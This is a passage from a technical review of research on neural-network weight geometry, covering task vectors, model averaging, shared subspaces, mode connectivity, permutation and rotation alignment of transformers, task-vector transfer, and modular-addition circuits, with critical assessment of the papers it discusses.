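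For a function to have a region in weight space, the points between the models must work too, and a trace of the training data does not show that they do. Gueta and colleagues therefore sampled random weighted averages of the models in a group and measured their loss. For every test, they kept the body of each model fixed and trained a new linear output layer, because the datasets have different labels. The table shows how often a model from the first group had a loss at least as low as one from the second.

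| Group | Fine-tuned models vs outsiders | Averages vs outsiders | Averages vs fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset (MNLI) | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| One task (inference) | 75.3% | 100% | 96.7% |
| All 12 datasets | 89.8% | 100% | 90% |

In the first two rows, the outsiders are models fine-tuned on other data. In the last row, they are copies of the base model with their weights moved in random directions by the average length of a task vector.

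The region also has a boundary. When Gueta and colleagues extended the line between two models past either one, the loss soon rose steeply. The fine-tuned models seem to lie near this boundary, with better models further inside.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning one base on one dataset leads to a single connected, bounded region, but much weaker evidence that the skill exists only there. The outsiders in the first row had never been trained on MNLI, so they would be expected to do worse on it. A stricter test would include good MNLI models produced with different training settings. Gueta and colleagues cite a study by Juneja and colleagues that found several separate low-loss basins for one task. The first row also rests on only five models fine-tuned on MNLI, and nearly all the experiments used one base and English classification tasks.

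The region seems to contain something more general than the individual tasks. For each of 12 datasets, Gueta and colleagues averaged the models fine-tuned on the other datasets, then trained a small subset of the averaged model's weights on the held-out dataset. This starting point beat the original base on nine datasets, tied on two and did worse on one. The average gain in accuracy was 3.06 points according to the abstract and 4.04 according to the body of the paper.

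### Why the middle of a region works better

The geometry of task vectors suggests why averages do so well. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) found that the task vectors of 50 fine-tuned copies of the image–text model CLIP had nearly the same length and nearly the same angle to one another.

Suppose every task vector has length 1 and every pair has a cosine of 0.5. We can write each vector as the sum of a part that all the models share and a private part, each about 0.71 long. If the private parts are perpendicular to one another, averaging 50 models leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the private part to a length of 0.10. The individual models lie on a thin shell, and their average lies close to its centre.

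If the shared part contains what the task requires and the parts unique to each model mostly reflect the seed, the average should outperform the individual models, as it usually did for RoBERTa. The average then locates the function better than any single trained model does. A practical way to look for a function is therefore to fine-tune the base several times and average the task vectors.

### One subspace for hundreds of models

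Researchers can also describe a collection of fine-tuned models by the directions in which their weights vary. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one image generator more than 60,000 times, each time to depict a different person. They modelled the weights as a subspace. Sampling a point in this subspace gives a new model, and moving an existing model's weights within it edits that model. Because these models share a base and do nearly the same task, a few directions plausibly describe most of their differences.

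Kaushik and colleagues make a far broader claim. They propose that networks with the same architecture converge on a shared low-dimensional subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their starting weights, task or data. They analysed over 1,200 models, with a procedure that has five steps:

1. Take the same layer from every model and collect its weight matrices.
2. Subtract an average.
3. Pool the columns (or rows) of all the matrices and find the directions along which they vary most.
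4. Keep the leading directions until they account for a chosen share of the variance.
5. Project a model's weights onto those directions and add the average back, which gives a reconstructed model.

The subspace is a good description if the reconstructed model still works. The more demanding test is to reconstruct a held-out model, which was not used to find the directions. The table gives the main results, with held-out models in the first four rows.

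| Collection | Starting point | Measure | Original | Reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 adapters for Mistral-7B | One base | Overlap with reference answers | 73.7 | 72.3 |
| About 500 vision transformers | One base | Accuracy | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| 9 ResNet-50 image classifiers | From scratch | Accuracy | 81.0% | 77.9% |
| 20 StyleGAN2 image generators | Mostly from scratch | Inception score (higher is better) | 3.208 | 3.204 |
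| 20 generators of 3D shapes | From scratch | Distance from true shape (lower is better) | 0.051 | 0.087 |

The paper also includes 50 fine-tuned Llama-3-8B models, 177 GPT-2 models and eight fine-tuned Flan-T5 models. For these it mainly reports how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. Many of the GPT-2 models belong to one uploader's series for software projects, so they are less varied than 177 unrelated models would be.

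### The effect of a common base

One objection is that models fine-tuned from one base will share a subspace because they share most of their weights. This applies to most of the collection, since about 1,000 of the 1,200 models are either vision transformers or Mistral adapters, and each group comes from a single base. Kaushik and colleagues describe the vision transformers as having varied initializations, but they list them as fine-tuned versions of one published model, vit-base-patch16-224.

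The average subtracted in step 2 determines whether the analysis removes the base. The simpler version subtracts a single average column, which leaves most of the base's structure in the data. For example, suppose the base matrix has columns (10, 0) and (−10, 0). One fine-tuned copy has columns (10, 1) and (−10, 0), and another has (10, 0) and (−10, 1). The first coordinate accounts for 99.8% of the variance across the four fine-tuned columns, so the method finds one direction that both models share. That direction comes entirely from the base, while everything the models learned is in the second coordinate.

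A fuller version subtracts the average of the whole matrices, which in this example removes the first coordinate. But step 5 adds the average back, so a reconstructed vision transformer starts as the average of hundreds of good models with a common base, and the RoBERTa experiments show that such averages can be good models. The right comparison would be a model that uses only the average and each task's own output layer. If that model scored close to 87.8%, the shared directions would be contributing very little.

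The Mistral adapters avoid this problem because their files don't contain the base weights. They use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the base weights unchanged and learns a change BA, the product of two thin matrices. Each adapter here has rank 16, so A has only 16 rows. Performance on held-out tasks rose from 55.8 with directions from 50 adapters to 71.9 with 250 and 72.3 with 450. Reconstructing adapters from the discarded directions worked far worse. These results suggest that changes for different tasks use common directions.

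The number of directions is harder to interpret. Kaushik and colleagues found most of the information in 16 or fewer directions, and each adapter also has rank 16. LoRA training usually starts the factor A from random numbers and the factor B from zero. If all 500 runs used the same seed, A would have started with the same 16 rows in each, and a shared subspace of about that size could appear in A even if the adapters learned nothing in common. That possibility wouldn't explain a shared subspace in B. Kaushik and colleagues also acknowledge that the factors aren't unique, since BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A) for any invertible R. Repeating the analysis on the product BA would address both concerns.

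### Models trained from scratch

The collections of models trained from scratch are much smaller, and the test on them is narrower than the claim suggests. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 connects each input channel to each output channel through a small grid of weights called a kernel. Kaushik and colleagues pooled these individual kernels. A 3 × 3 kernel has nine numbers, so the shared subspace can have at most nine dimensions.

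Of the 52 layers tested in the standard ResNet-50, 36 have 1 × 1 kernels, which are single numbers. One direction always reconstructs a single number exactly, so the test can't damage about half of the network's weights. In the remaining layers, each model keeps its own coefficients, which specify the strength of every connection between channels. The result therefore shows that different networks build their kernels from a few similar spatial patterns, but not that they connect their channels in similar ways. Those connections are a large part of what distinguishes a car detector from a dog detector.

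Even with this advantage, accuracy depended heavily on how many directions were kept. Held-out ResNets scored 56.7% when the kept directions covered 60% of the variance, 77.9% at 80% and 80.9% at 95%.

The StyleGAN2 analysis also pooled kernels. The reconstructed generators had almost the same average quality score as the originals, but their images differed from the original images by a typical pixel error of about 10% of the full range.

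The 3D generators are the most relevant case, because they were trained from scratch and the analysis used whole weight matrices. Reconstruction raised the average distance from the true shape by about 70%, and the results varied widely between models. The directions covered 95% of the variance, which ensures a fairly close match to the pooled weights whether or not the models have anything in common. A more informative test would compare the number of directions required with the number required for unrelated matrices of the same size.

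Kaushik and colleagues write that their mathematics "does not prove universality for the networks we study". Their main theorem shows that if tasks come at random from some distribution, the error in the estimated subspace falls with the square root of the number of tasks, apart from a term for errors in learning each task. This would hold even if the leading directions captured little of the variance. The link from functions to weights also assumes small, nearly linear changes around shared pretrained weights, so it fits the fine-tuned collections much better than the independent ones.

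A shared subspace would not by itself locate a function either. If 500 tasks all use the same directions, the information about which task a model has learned must be in the coefficients. The subspace does narrow the search. When Kaushik and colleagues trained only about 10,000 coefficients of a vision transformer instead of all 86 million weights, accuracy on a set of 100 everyday object classes was 90.1%, compared with 92.8% for full training. On a flower dataset, it was 90.1% instead of 98.8%, so some tasks depend more on directions outside the subspace.

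### Random changes that improve a model

The idea of one region per function faces a different challenge if good models lie all around the base. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to every weight of a pretrained model and counted how often the result improved on a task. They define the *solution density* as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where s is the task score, m is the required gain, and each entry of ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005.

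Across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density rose steadily with size. Nearly every random change hurt the small models, while many improved the large ones. The improved models were also specialized. Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and found that the rankings for different tasks were less correlated in larger models.

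Gan and Isola then used random search as a training method. They tried thousands of noisy copies, kept the 50 that did best on the training questions, and took a majority vote among their answers. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods that used the same amount of training computation. Because the copies were chosen on separate data, luck in the selection doesn't explain the results. They acknowledge that some of the gain came from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning.

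In a model with 7 billion weights, two random changes typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, so two noisy copies that both improve at arithmetic lie in almost perpendicular directions from the base. They would not form a cluster like those in RoBERTa, which seems at first to rule out a single place for a skill.

But a single direction could produce the same pattern. If the score changes almost linearly near the base, a change ε alters it by about g·ε for some fixed vector g. Half of all random changes then improve the score, because half have a positive component along g. If the effect of the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, about 2.3% of changes will bring a gain of at least 5 points. These changes look unrelated because nearly all of each one is irrelevant to the task, but they all have a small positive component along g.

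Under the same assumption, the correlation between two tasks across the noisy copies equals the cosine between their vectors g. The low correlations in large models would then mean that different tasks have nearly perpendicular directions, which fits the idea that each task has its own place. Averaging many successful changes would be a good test of the linear assumption. If it holds, the average should keep the component the changes share and lose most of the rest, just as averaging fine-tuned models removes what is specific to each model.

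The linear picture can't be complete, because it predicts that half of all small changes will help, but most of them hurt the small models, which seem to sit near a local peak in performance. Gan and Isola also tested toy networks that predict the next value of a curve. Noise produced useful specialists when the network had been pretrained on several types of curve. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect on them, and small changes had almost no effect on an untrained network.

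The two sets of experiments are compatible if the regions in RoBERTa cover the weights that training on a task usually reaches, but not all the weights that give a model the skill. RoBERTa-base is smaller than any of the Qwen models, so its poor results after random shifts are unsurprising. If a large model's weights lie outside the usual region for a skill, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

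### Traits that depend on a shared starting point

Experiments that train one model on another's output give some evidence that a common base matters. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no apparent connection to owls. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student had different bases.

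Suppose, for example, that one weight, a, affects both the numbers a model writes and its preference for owls, which equals 2a. Training raises the teacher's a from 1 to 1.1. A student that also starts with a = 1 can imitate the teacher's numbers by raising a to 1.1, which also raises its preference for owls from 2 to 2.2. A student from another base might use separate weights for numbers and owls, so it could learn the numbers without the preference.

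The argument extends to large networks if the teacher's task vector τ is small. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, on whatever inputs the student trains on. The teacher's outputs differ from the base's by about Jτ. One small training step with squared error therefore moves the student by ηJᵀJτ, where η is a positive step size. The inner product of this step with τ is

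η τᵀJᵀJτ = η‖Jτ‖²,

which is never negative. A student with the same base therefore moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it, but not away, even if the training inputs have nothing to do with the trait. With a different base, the student has different derivatives and the guarantee no longer holds.

Later studies have reported exceptions, in which traits passed between models with different bases. These exceptions are consistent with the argument, which shows that a common base is sufficient for some movement towards the teacher, but not that it is necessary. If two separately trained models respond similarly to subtle patterns in text, a trait could pass between them even if their raw weights do not match.

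## Aligning the weights of independently trained models

Two models trained from different seeds have no common starting point to keep their weights in matching positions. To compare the models, a researcher first has to transform the weights of one or both so that they line up, without changing either model's outputs. Researchers usually check the alignment by averaging the two models' weights and measuring how well the averaged model works.

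### Linear mode connectivity and the loss barrier

Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of two models with the same architecture, and let L be the loss on some dataset. The points on the straight line between the models are

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, with λ between 0 and 1.

The *loss barrier* is the highest loss on this line minus the average loss of its two ends:

max_λ L(θ(λ)) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)).

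If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode connected. A "mode" here is a solution that training has found.

In an extreme case, averaging the weights of the two-unit network (1, −1, 2, 3) and its reordered copy (−1, 1, 3, 2) gives a network that outputs zero for every input. Suppose the correct outputs are 2 at x = 1 and 3 at x = −1, and the loss is the mean squared error. Both original networks have a loss of 0, and the averaged network has a loss of (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5, so the barrier is 6.5. If we put the copy's units back in the original order before averaging, the two sets of weights are identical and the barrier is 0.

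Alignment doesn't make the weights of real models identical, but averaging them is still a demanding test of whether the models' units match. If unit 12 detects wheels in one model and fur in the other, the averaged unit detects neither well, and the errors spread to later layers. A low barrier after alignment therefore suggests that the models have learned roughly the same solution, with most parts of one having a counterpart that does similar work in the other.

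This argument works only if the line is straight. Researchers can often join independently trained models by a curved path of low loss without aligning them, but the wiring can change gradually along such a path, so the path is little evidence of which weights correspond. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight low-loss paths usually appear only when the models share the early part of their training or when someone has aligned them using their symmetries.

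### Matching neurons one to one

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that two networks given ordinary training from different starting weights are linearly mode connected once their neurons are put in matching order. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa tested this in *Git Re-Basin* (2022), whose name refers to moving one network into the other's basin, or region of low loss.

Their weight-matching method needs no data. As Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, it looks for one permutation P_ℓ per hidden layer so that together they maximise

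Σ_ℓ ⟨W_ℓᴮ, P_ℓ W_ℓᴬ P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ⟩,

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies the matching entries of two matrices and adds up the results. Each row of W_ℓ holds one unit's incoming weights. P_ℓ reorders the units of layer ℓ, and P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ adjusts for the new order of the layer before. Finding the best permutations for all layers at once is too hard in general, so the method improves one layer at a time:

1. Start with every layer in its original order.
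2. Pick one layer and hold the others fixed.
3. Score every possible pair of units, one from each model, by the inner products of their incoming and outgoing weights.
4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, using the Hungarian algorithm.
5. Repeat with the other layers until the pairings stop changing.

Suppose model A is the two-unit network (1, −1, 2, 3) and model B has weights (−1.1, 0.9, 2.8, 2.1). With B's units in their original order, the score is −1.1 − 0.9 + 5.6 + 6.3 = 9.9. With the units swapped, it is 0.9 + 1.1 + 4.2 + 8.4 = 14.6, so the method swaps them. In a deep network, the method may miss the best alignment because each step optimizes only one layer.

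According to Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) in *BUMP*, the original success covered only networks that used layer normalization and were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. In their own experiments with ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the barrier remained large after matching at both the standard width and twice that width. Jordan and colleagues later extended the original result to networks with batch normalization or no normalization by correcting the activations of the averaged network.

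Width probably helps because a wider layer gives each unit more candidates to match. Normalization helps because it restores the scale of the signal, which shrinks when matched units are averaged. If two matched units have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, their average has only 75% of that variance. Without rescaling, the signal then shrinks by about 13% at each such layer, or by about three quarters over ten layers.

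Kiss and colleagues also found evidence that matched weights correspond individually, at least in wide networks. They aligned 50 pairs of ResNet-20 models at 16 times the usual width, then moved each model's weights 10% of the way towards its partner's. Accuracy on new images rose by an average of 0.18 percentage points. When they skipped the alignment, it fell by 0.07 points. When they reversed the direction of movement for a random half of the weights, keeping each step the same size, it fell by 0.08 points. The gain is tiny, but it depends on moving each weight towards its match in the other model.

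### The first zero barriers between transformers

Aligning transformers takes more than reordering neurons, because their residual streams can also differ by a rotation. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) accounted for this rotation and the symmetries of attention heads in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. They trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, and two small GPT-2-type language models. The table shows the barriers.

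| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reordering the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, rotating the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching starts from the result of weight matching. It mixes the two models, measures the mixture's loss on training data, and adjusts the transformations to reduce that loss. The transformations never change what either original model computes.

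The barrier for language models is easier to interpret as a ratio of *perplexities*. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. A barrier of 0.41 means the worst mixture has about 1.5 times the perplexity of the originals.

Weight matching alone, which uses no data, removed 64–79% of the barrier in these models. Theus and colleagues found that learning then left the pairings of neurons and heads essentially the same and mainly rotated the residual stream further, mostly by angles of less than 45°. This rotation could matter to someone transferring a concept direction between models, because two directions 45° apart have a cosine of only 0.71, though they call it a minor adjustment.

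The method can also align vision transformers of different widths by first expanding the narrower one without changing its function. For streams of 256 and 512 dimensions, mixtures close to the wider model had no barrier, but the loss rose noticeably near the narrower one.

### Aligning large pretrained models

Li and Shen applied the approach to public models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their version of weight matching fits a Procrustes rotation to the weights that read from and write to the residual stream. It pairs attention heads by comparing the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, which don't depend on a head's internal coordinates. It then pairs feed-forward neurons much as *Git Re-Basin* does.

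Learned matching refines this solution by transforming one of the models. Li and Shen instead learn a transformation for each model, which they call *dual learned matching*. They keep the pairings of heads and neurons fixed and repeat four steps:

1. Apply the current transformations to both models.
2. Choose a random λ and mix the transformed weights.
3. Measure the mixture's loss on a batch of data.
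4. Adjust the transformations to reduce that loss.

Transforming both models instead of one doesn't make any new alignments possible. Rotating model A by G_A and model B by G_B gives the same mixtures as rotating only B, by G_B G_Aᵀ, and then rotating the whole mixture by G_A. The last rotation is a symmetry, so it doesn't change the outputs. The advantage must therefore come from easier optimization.

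| Model pair | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned matching | Dual learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 6.57 | 6.50 | 2.00 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Without alignment, the midpoint between the two Pythia-160M models had a perplexity of about 36,000 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. After dual matching, the worst mixture had a perplexity of 82, compared with 71 and 65 for the original models. A version that transformed only one model already reached 0.27 for Pythia-160M and 1.05 for ViT-Base, so more than half of the gain over the earlier method came from using more symmetries and parameterizing them better.

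The vision results are less impressive than the abstract suggests. ViT-Large's accuracy stayed above 69% along the whole line between the two original models, but those models scored 86% and 83%.

### What the paired models had in common

Each Pythia pair consists of a model trained on The Pile and one trained on a copy with duplicate documents removed, so their training data overlapped heavily. Li and Shen don't say whether the two models also started from the same weights, but the large barriers before alignment show that they ended up with different coordinates either way.

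One ViT-Base model was trained on ImageNet-21k, a large image collection, then fine-tuned on the smaller ImageNet-1k, while the other was trained only on ImageNet-1k. The training data differed most clearly between two 1.8-billion-parameter language models, one trained on The Pile and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Their barrier fell from 7.50 to 0.55, so a fairly low barrier may not require heavily overlapping data.

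OLMo-7B and its twin release, OLMo-7B-Twin-2T, were harder to align. Alignment lowered their barrier from 8.10 to 1.53, but the worst mixture still had a perplexity of 52, compared with about 11 for the original models. Pythia-6.9B is similar in size and its barrier was only 0.18, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialization and optimization also matter. They used a lower learning rate to align OLMo-7B than Pythia-6.9B, so a longer search or a higher learning rate might have lowered the barrier further.

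The choice of optimizer may also affect alignment. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and with the newer optimizer Muon. The two optimizers produced weight matrices with visibly different singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Rotations and reorderings leave singular values unchanged, so they could not make these matrices coincide. Curved low-loss paths still connected the models.

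Zhang and colleagues proved a stronger separation in a small two-layer network, where AdamW and Muon reached separate regions of zero loss and every path between them, straight or curved, crossed a loss barrier. Two models can therefore fit the same data perfectly without being versions of the same solution.

### Does a low barrier reveal a common geometry?

Li and Shen connect their results to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and suggest that the convergence of representations extends to weight space. The main difficulty is that they found their alignments by searching for low interpolation loss, which is also the result they report. Matching the weights directly, without this objective, barely lowered the loss barrier for Pythia-160M and raised it for Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B.

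For Pythia-6.9B, the search could adjust more than 8 million numbers in the rotation of the residual stream alone, and more for each attention head. The transformations can't change the original models, but they change every mixture of those models, so training the transformations on WikiText can adapt the mixtures to WikiText.

The perplexities suggest that training on the interpolation loss adapted the mixtures to WikiText. The two Pythia-6.9B models scored 13.2 and 13.0 on WikiText, while a mixture one tenth of the way along the line between them scored 16.2 before alignment and 9.7 after it. Kiss and colleagues also found small gains near the ends of the line without training on the interpolation loss, so adaptation to WikiText may not account for the whole improvement. But alignment alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a perplexity about a quarter lower than that of the original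 models.

Results on other material are less favourable. The table gives accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions for Pythia-1B, whose barrier on WikiText was only 0.23.

| Test | Original model | Mixture before alignment | Mixture after dual matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 71.0% | 54.4% | 56.4% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 83.9% | 35.5% | 64.4% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 56.7% | 29.1% | 37.2% |

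Alignment recovered 60% of the lost accuracy on SciQ, 29% on ARC-Easy and 12% on PIQA. If the two models were close to symmetric copies, their mixture should have kept most of the models' ability on all three. Li and Shen acknowledge the problem and point out that they trained the transformations on only a few hundred million tokens, with no examples of such tasks.

The failure of weight matching isn't strong evidence against a common geometry either. Weight matching treats every weight as equally important, although a few may matter far more than the rest. In Murphy and Brostow's experiments, rotations carried word directions between language models quite well when they were fitted to J-lens vectors, without optimizing the loss of a mixture. If the rotation learned by Li and Shen's method agreed with one fitted to activations on ordinary text, that would be good evidence that the method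 had found structure already present in both models. Aligning two models that learned unrelated material would also help, by showing how low the search can push the barrier when there is little to match.

So far, the evidence for a common weight geometry is fairly good for small models that differ only in their seeds, where weight matching alone achieves much of the alignment, but considerably weaker for large pretrained models. Li and Shen's method also requires compatible architectures, dimensions and tokenizers, so it cannot show whether Llama and Gemma share a weight geometry.

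### Do the weights for one concept coincide?

Even a barrier of zero would not show where a particular concept is, because the loss is an average over many inputs. If a concept matters for one token in 10,000, and mixing the models raises the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.0005. The weights for that concept could therefore be in unrelated places in the two models without producing a noticeable barrier.

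A more direct way to compare weights is by the words they promote. When a feed-forward neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream. We can score each token by the inner product of v with the token's embedding, which is its vector in the model. Rotating the residual stream leaves these scores unchanged. A neuron that promotes "dog" therefore has a high score for "dog" whatever coordinates the model uses, and two models with the same vocabulary can be compared without fitting a rotation. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) did this with versions of BERT, an early language model, trained from different seeds. Layers matched across models when compared by these scores, but the match looked random when they were compared by the raw vectors. This is good evidence that corresponding layers have similar functions, but weaker evidence about individual concepts.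 The method is also less suited to concepts that don't correspond to particular words.

A stricter test is to change one model's behaviour, carry the same change in weights through an alignment, and see whether it works in the other model. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues did this with task vectors. They used two CLIP image–text models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. They fine-tuned model A on an image classification task, reordered the resulting task vector τ with a permutation π fitted to the weights of A and B, and added it to model B:

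θ_B + π(τ).

The alignment method TransFusion matches whole attention heads before matching units inside each head, so it never mixes units from different heads. The table shows how each version of the task vector changed model B's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | B before | τ without alignment | Git Re-Basin | TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 49.02% | −7.62 | +0.95 | +4.95 |
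| Textures | 47.50% | −0.15 | −0.91 | +0.21 |
| Traffic signs | 43.42% | −5.39 | +0.76 | +1.10 |
| House numbers | 45.97% | −22.00 | +0.79 | +3.64 |

Alignment prevented most of the damage, which suggests that the permutation captured a real correspondence between the models. But the gains are small compared with those from fine-tuning. In a later paper, *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers tested TransFusion on another pair of CLIP models and five tasks. The second model's average accuracy was 54.4% before the transfer, 55.7% after it, and 94.7% when they fine-tuned it directly. The transfer therefore improved accuracy by about 3% as much as direct fine-tuning did.

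This is weak evidence that aligned models keep a skill in the same weights, but it doesn't rule it out. TransFusion only reorders units, but Theus and colleagues had to rotate the residual stream to eliminate the barrier between transformers. A task vector moved through a learned rotation might work better, but Li and Shen did not try this.

*Gradient-Sign Masking* gets better results without aligning the models. It computes the gradient of B's loss on a few labelled examples and keeps an entry of A's task vector only if it would move B's weight in a direction that lowers the loss. With one example per class, average accuracy rose to 64.5%, compared with 59.9% for fine-tuning B on the same examples. The old task vector therefore seems to help, though the examples from B's new task also contribute to the accuracy.

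The paper also reports a much higher score, 85.7%, for an idealized version that keeps only the entries of A's task vector whose signs agree with B's own task vector. This score doesn't by itself show that the two models learn a task through similar changes to their weights, because unrelated task vectors could produce much the same effect. If the entries of both vectors are independent Gaussian noise, about half of the signs agree by chance, and keeping only those entries gives a vector with a cosine of 0.45 to B's task vector. That is a very strong resemblance in a space with millions of dimensions, and it comes entirely from using B's signs to choose the entries. Applying the same filter to a random vector instead would show how much A's task vector contributes.

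Task vectors are also an imprecise way to locate a concept, since each one changes weights throughout the network. A more precise test would edit a single fact or disable a known circuit in one model, use the alignment to transfer that change to the other model, and check whether it has the same effect there and no other effects. It is unclear whether anyone has done this for independently trained models.

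For models of different widths, *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) argues that matching the weights directly is ill-posed, because padding or projecting a weight change does not preserve its effect. Its method instead identifies a task by how fine-tuning changes the first model's representations, then looks for a weight change in the second model that has the same effect.

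## Judging whether a shared region does the same work

Two networks can use the same algorithm even if no linear map connects their representations, and fitting a map between their representations does not show that they rely on the same information. The clearest evidence about algorithms comes from small networks that do arithmetic, because researchers can work out nearly everything such a network computes.

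### Addition on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Clocks do this with hours, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. The network first memorised the training pairs and learned to answer new ones only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed generalisation is known as *grokking*.

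The trained network adds a and b in four steps:

1. The embedding places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two points using trigonometric identities such as cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos w(a + b − c), which has its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.
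4. It adds up these values over all the circles.

One circle isn't enough because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two waves rules it out.

This network used five of the 56 possible frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed the corresponding directions from the feed-forward activations, the loss was higher than uniform guessing would give. Removing all the other frequencies from the outputs instead reduced the test loss by 70%.

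### What five seeds had in common

Nanda and colleagues repeated the training with four more seeds. Every run learned the same algorithm, and in each one, removing the key frequencies made the network worse than guessing. But the frequencies differed:

| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
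| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Three of the ten pairs of runs share one frequency, and the other seven share none. This is about the overlap we would expect by chance, since there would be about 2.8 matches across the ten pairs if each run's frequencies were random.

Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the 113 numbers. So if the embeddings contained only the key frequencies, linear CKA between the main run and seed 1 would be exactly zero, and no linear map could predict one network's embeddings from the other's better than simply guessing their average. All four claims about place would fail for these embeddings, even though both networks solve the task by the same method.

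A correspondence exists, but a researcher can't find it using anchors that pair each number with itself. Multiplying every number by 7 turns the frequency-2 circle into the frequency-14 circle and preserves addition, because 7a + 7b = 7(a + b). A researcher would have to know the structure of the task to think of this relabelling. The relabelling also matches only one circle at a time, since multiplying by 7 doesn't turn the rest of seed 1's frequencies into those of the main run.

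The five runs also learned to generalise at different times, although all finished memorising after about 1,400 passes. In the main run, the circuit formed mostly between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the test loss stayed flat. During such a plateau, two networks can perform equally badly on new pairs even though only one has most of the circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes grokking as the setting where researchers have tracked a hidden circuit most completely.

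Modular addition may be an unusually bad case for matching geometry, because many frequencies work about equally well. Training on language probably favors particular features more strongly.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some seemed to use a different algorithm. They call the algorithm described above the *Clock*, because it adds angles, and the new one the *Pizza*, because it works inside the circle.

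Suppose the 12 hours lie on a circle of radius 1, 30° apart. To add 1 and 3, the Clock adds 30° and 90° to get 120°, which is 4 o'clock. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two hours, which is at 60° and 0.87 from the centre. 8 + 8 is also 4 o'clock, and its midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, at 240°. All pairs of hours that add up to 4 o'clock have midpoints on this line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line a midpoint is on.

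The Pizza method works poorly for opposite hours, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. Networks can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

The two algorithms give different scores to an answer c:

- Clock: cos w(a + b − c)
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor in the Pizza algorithm is the midpoint's distance from the centre. A Pizza network's confidence should therefore be lower when a and b are far apart on the circle, while a Clock network's should not depend on a − b.

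Zhong and colleagues used this difference to compare two transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention. When they kept only one circle in the fixed-attention model, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. They also scored how independent the correct answer's output was of a − b, from 0 (fully dependent) to 1 (fully independent). The fixed-attention model scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

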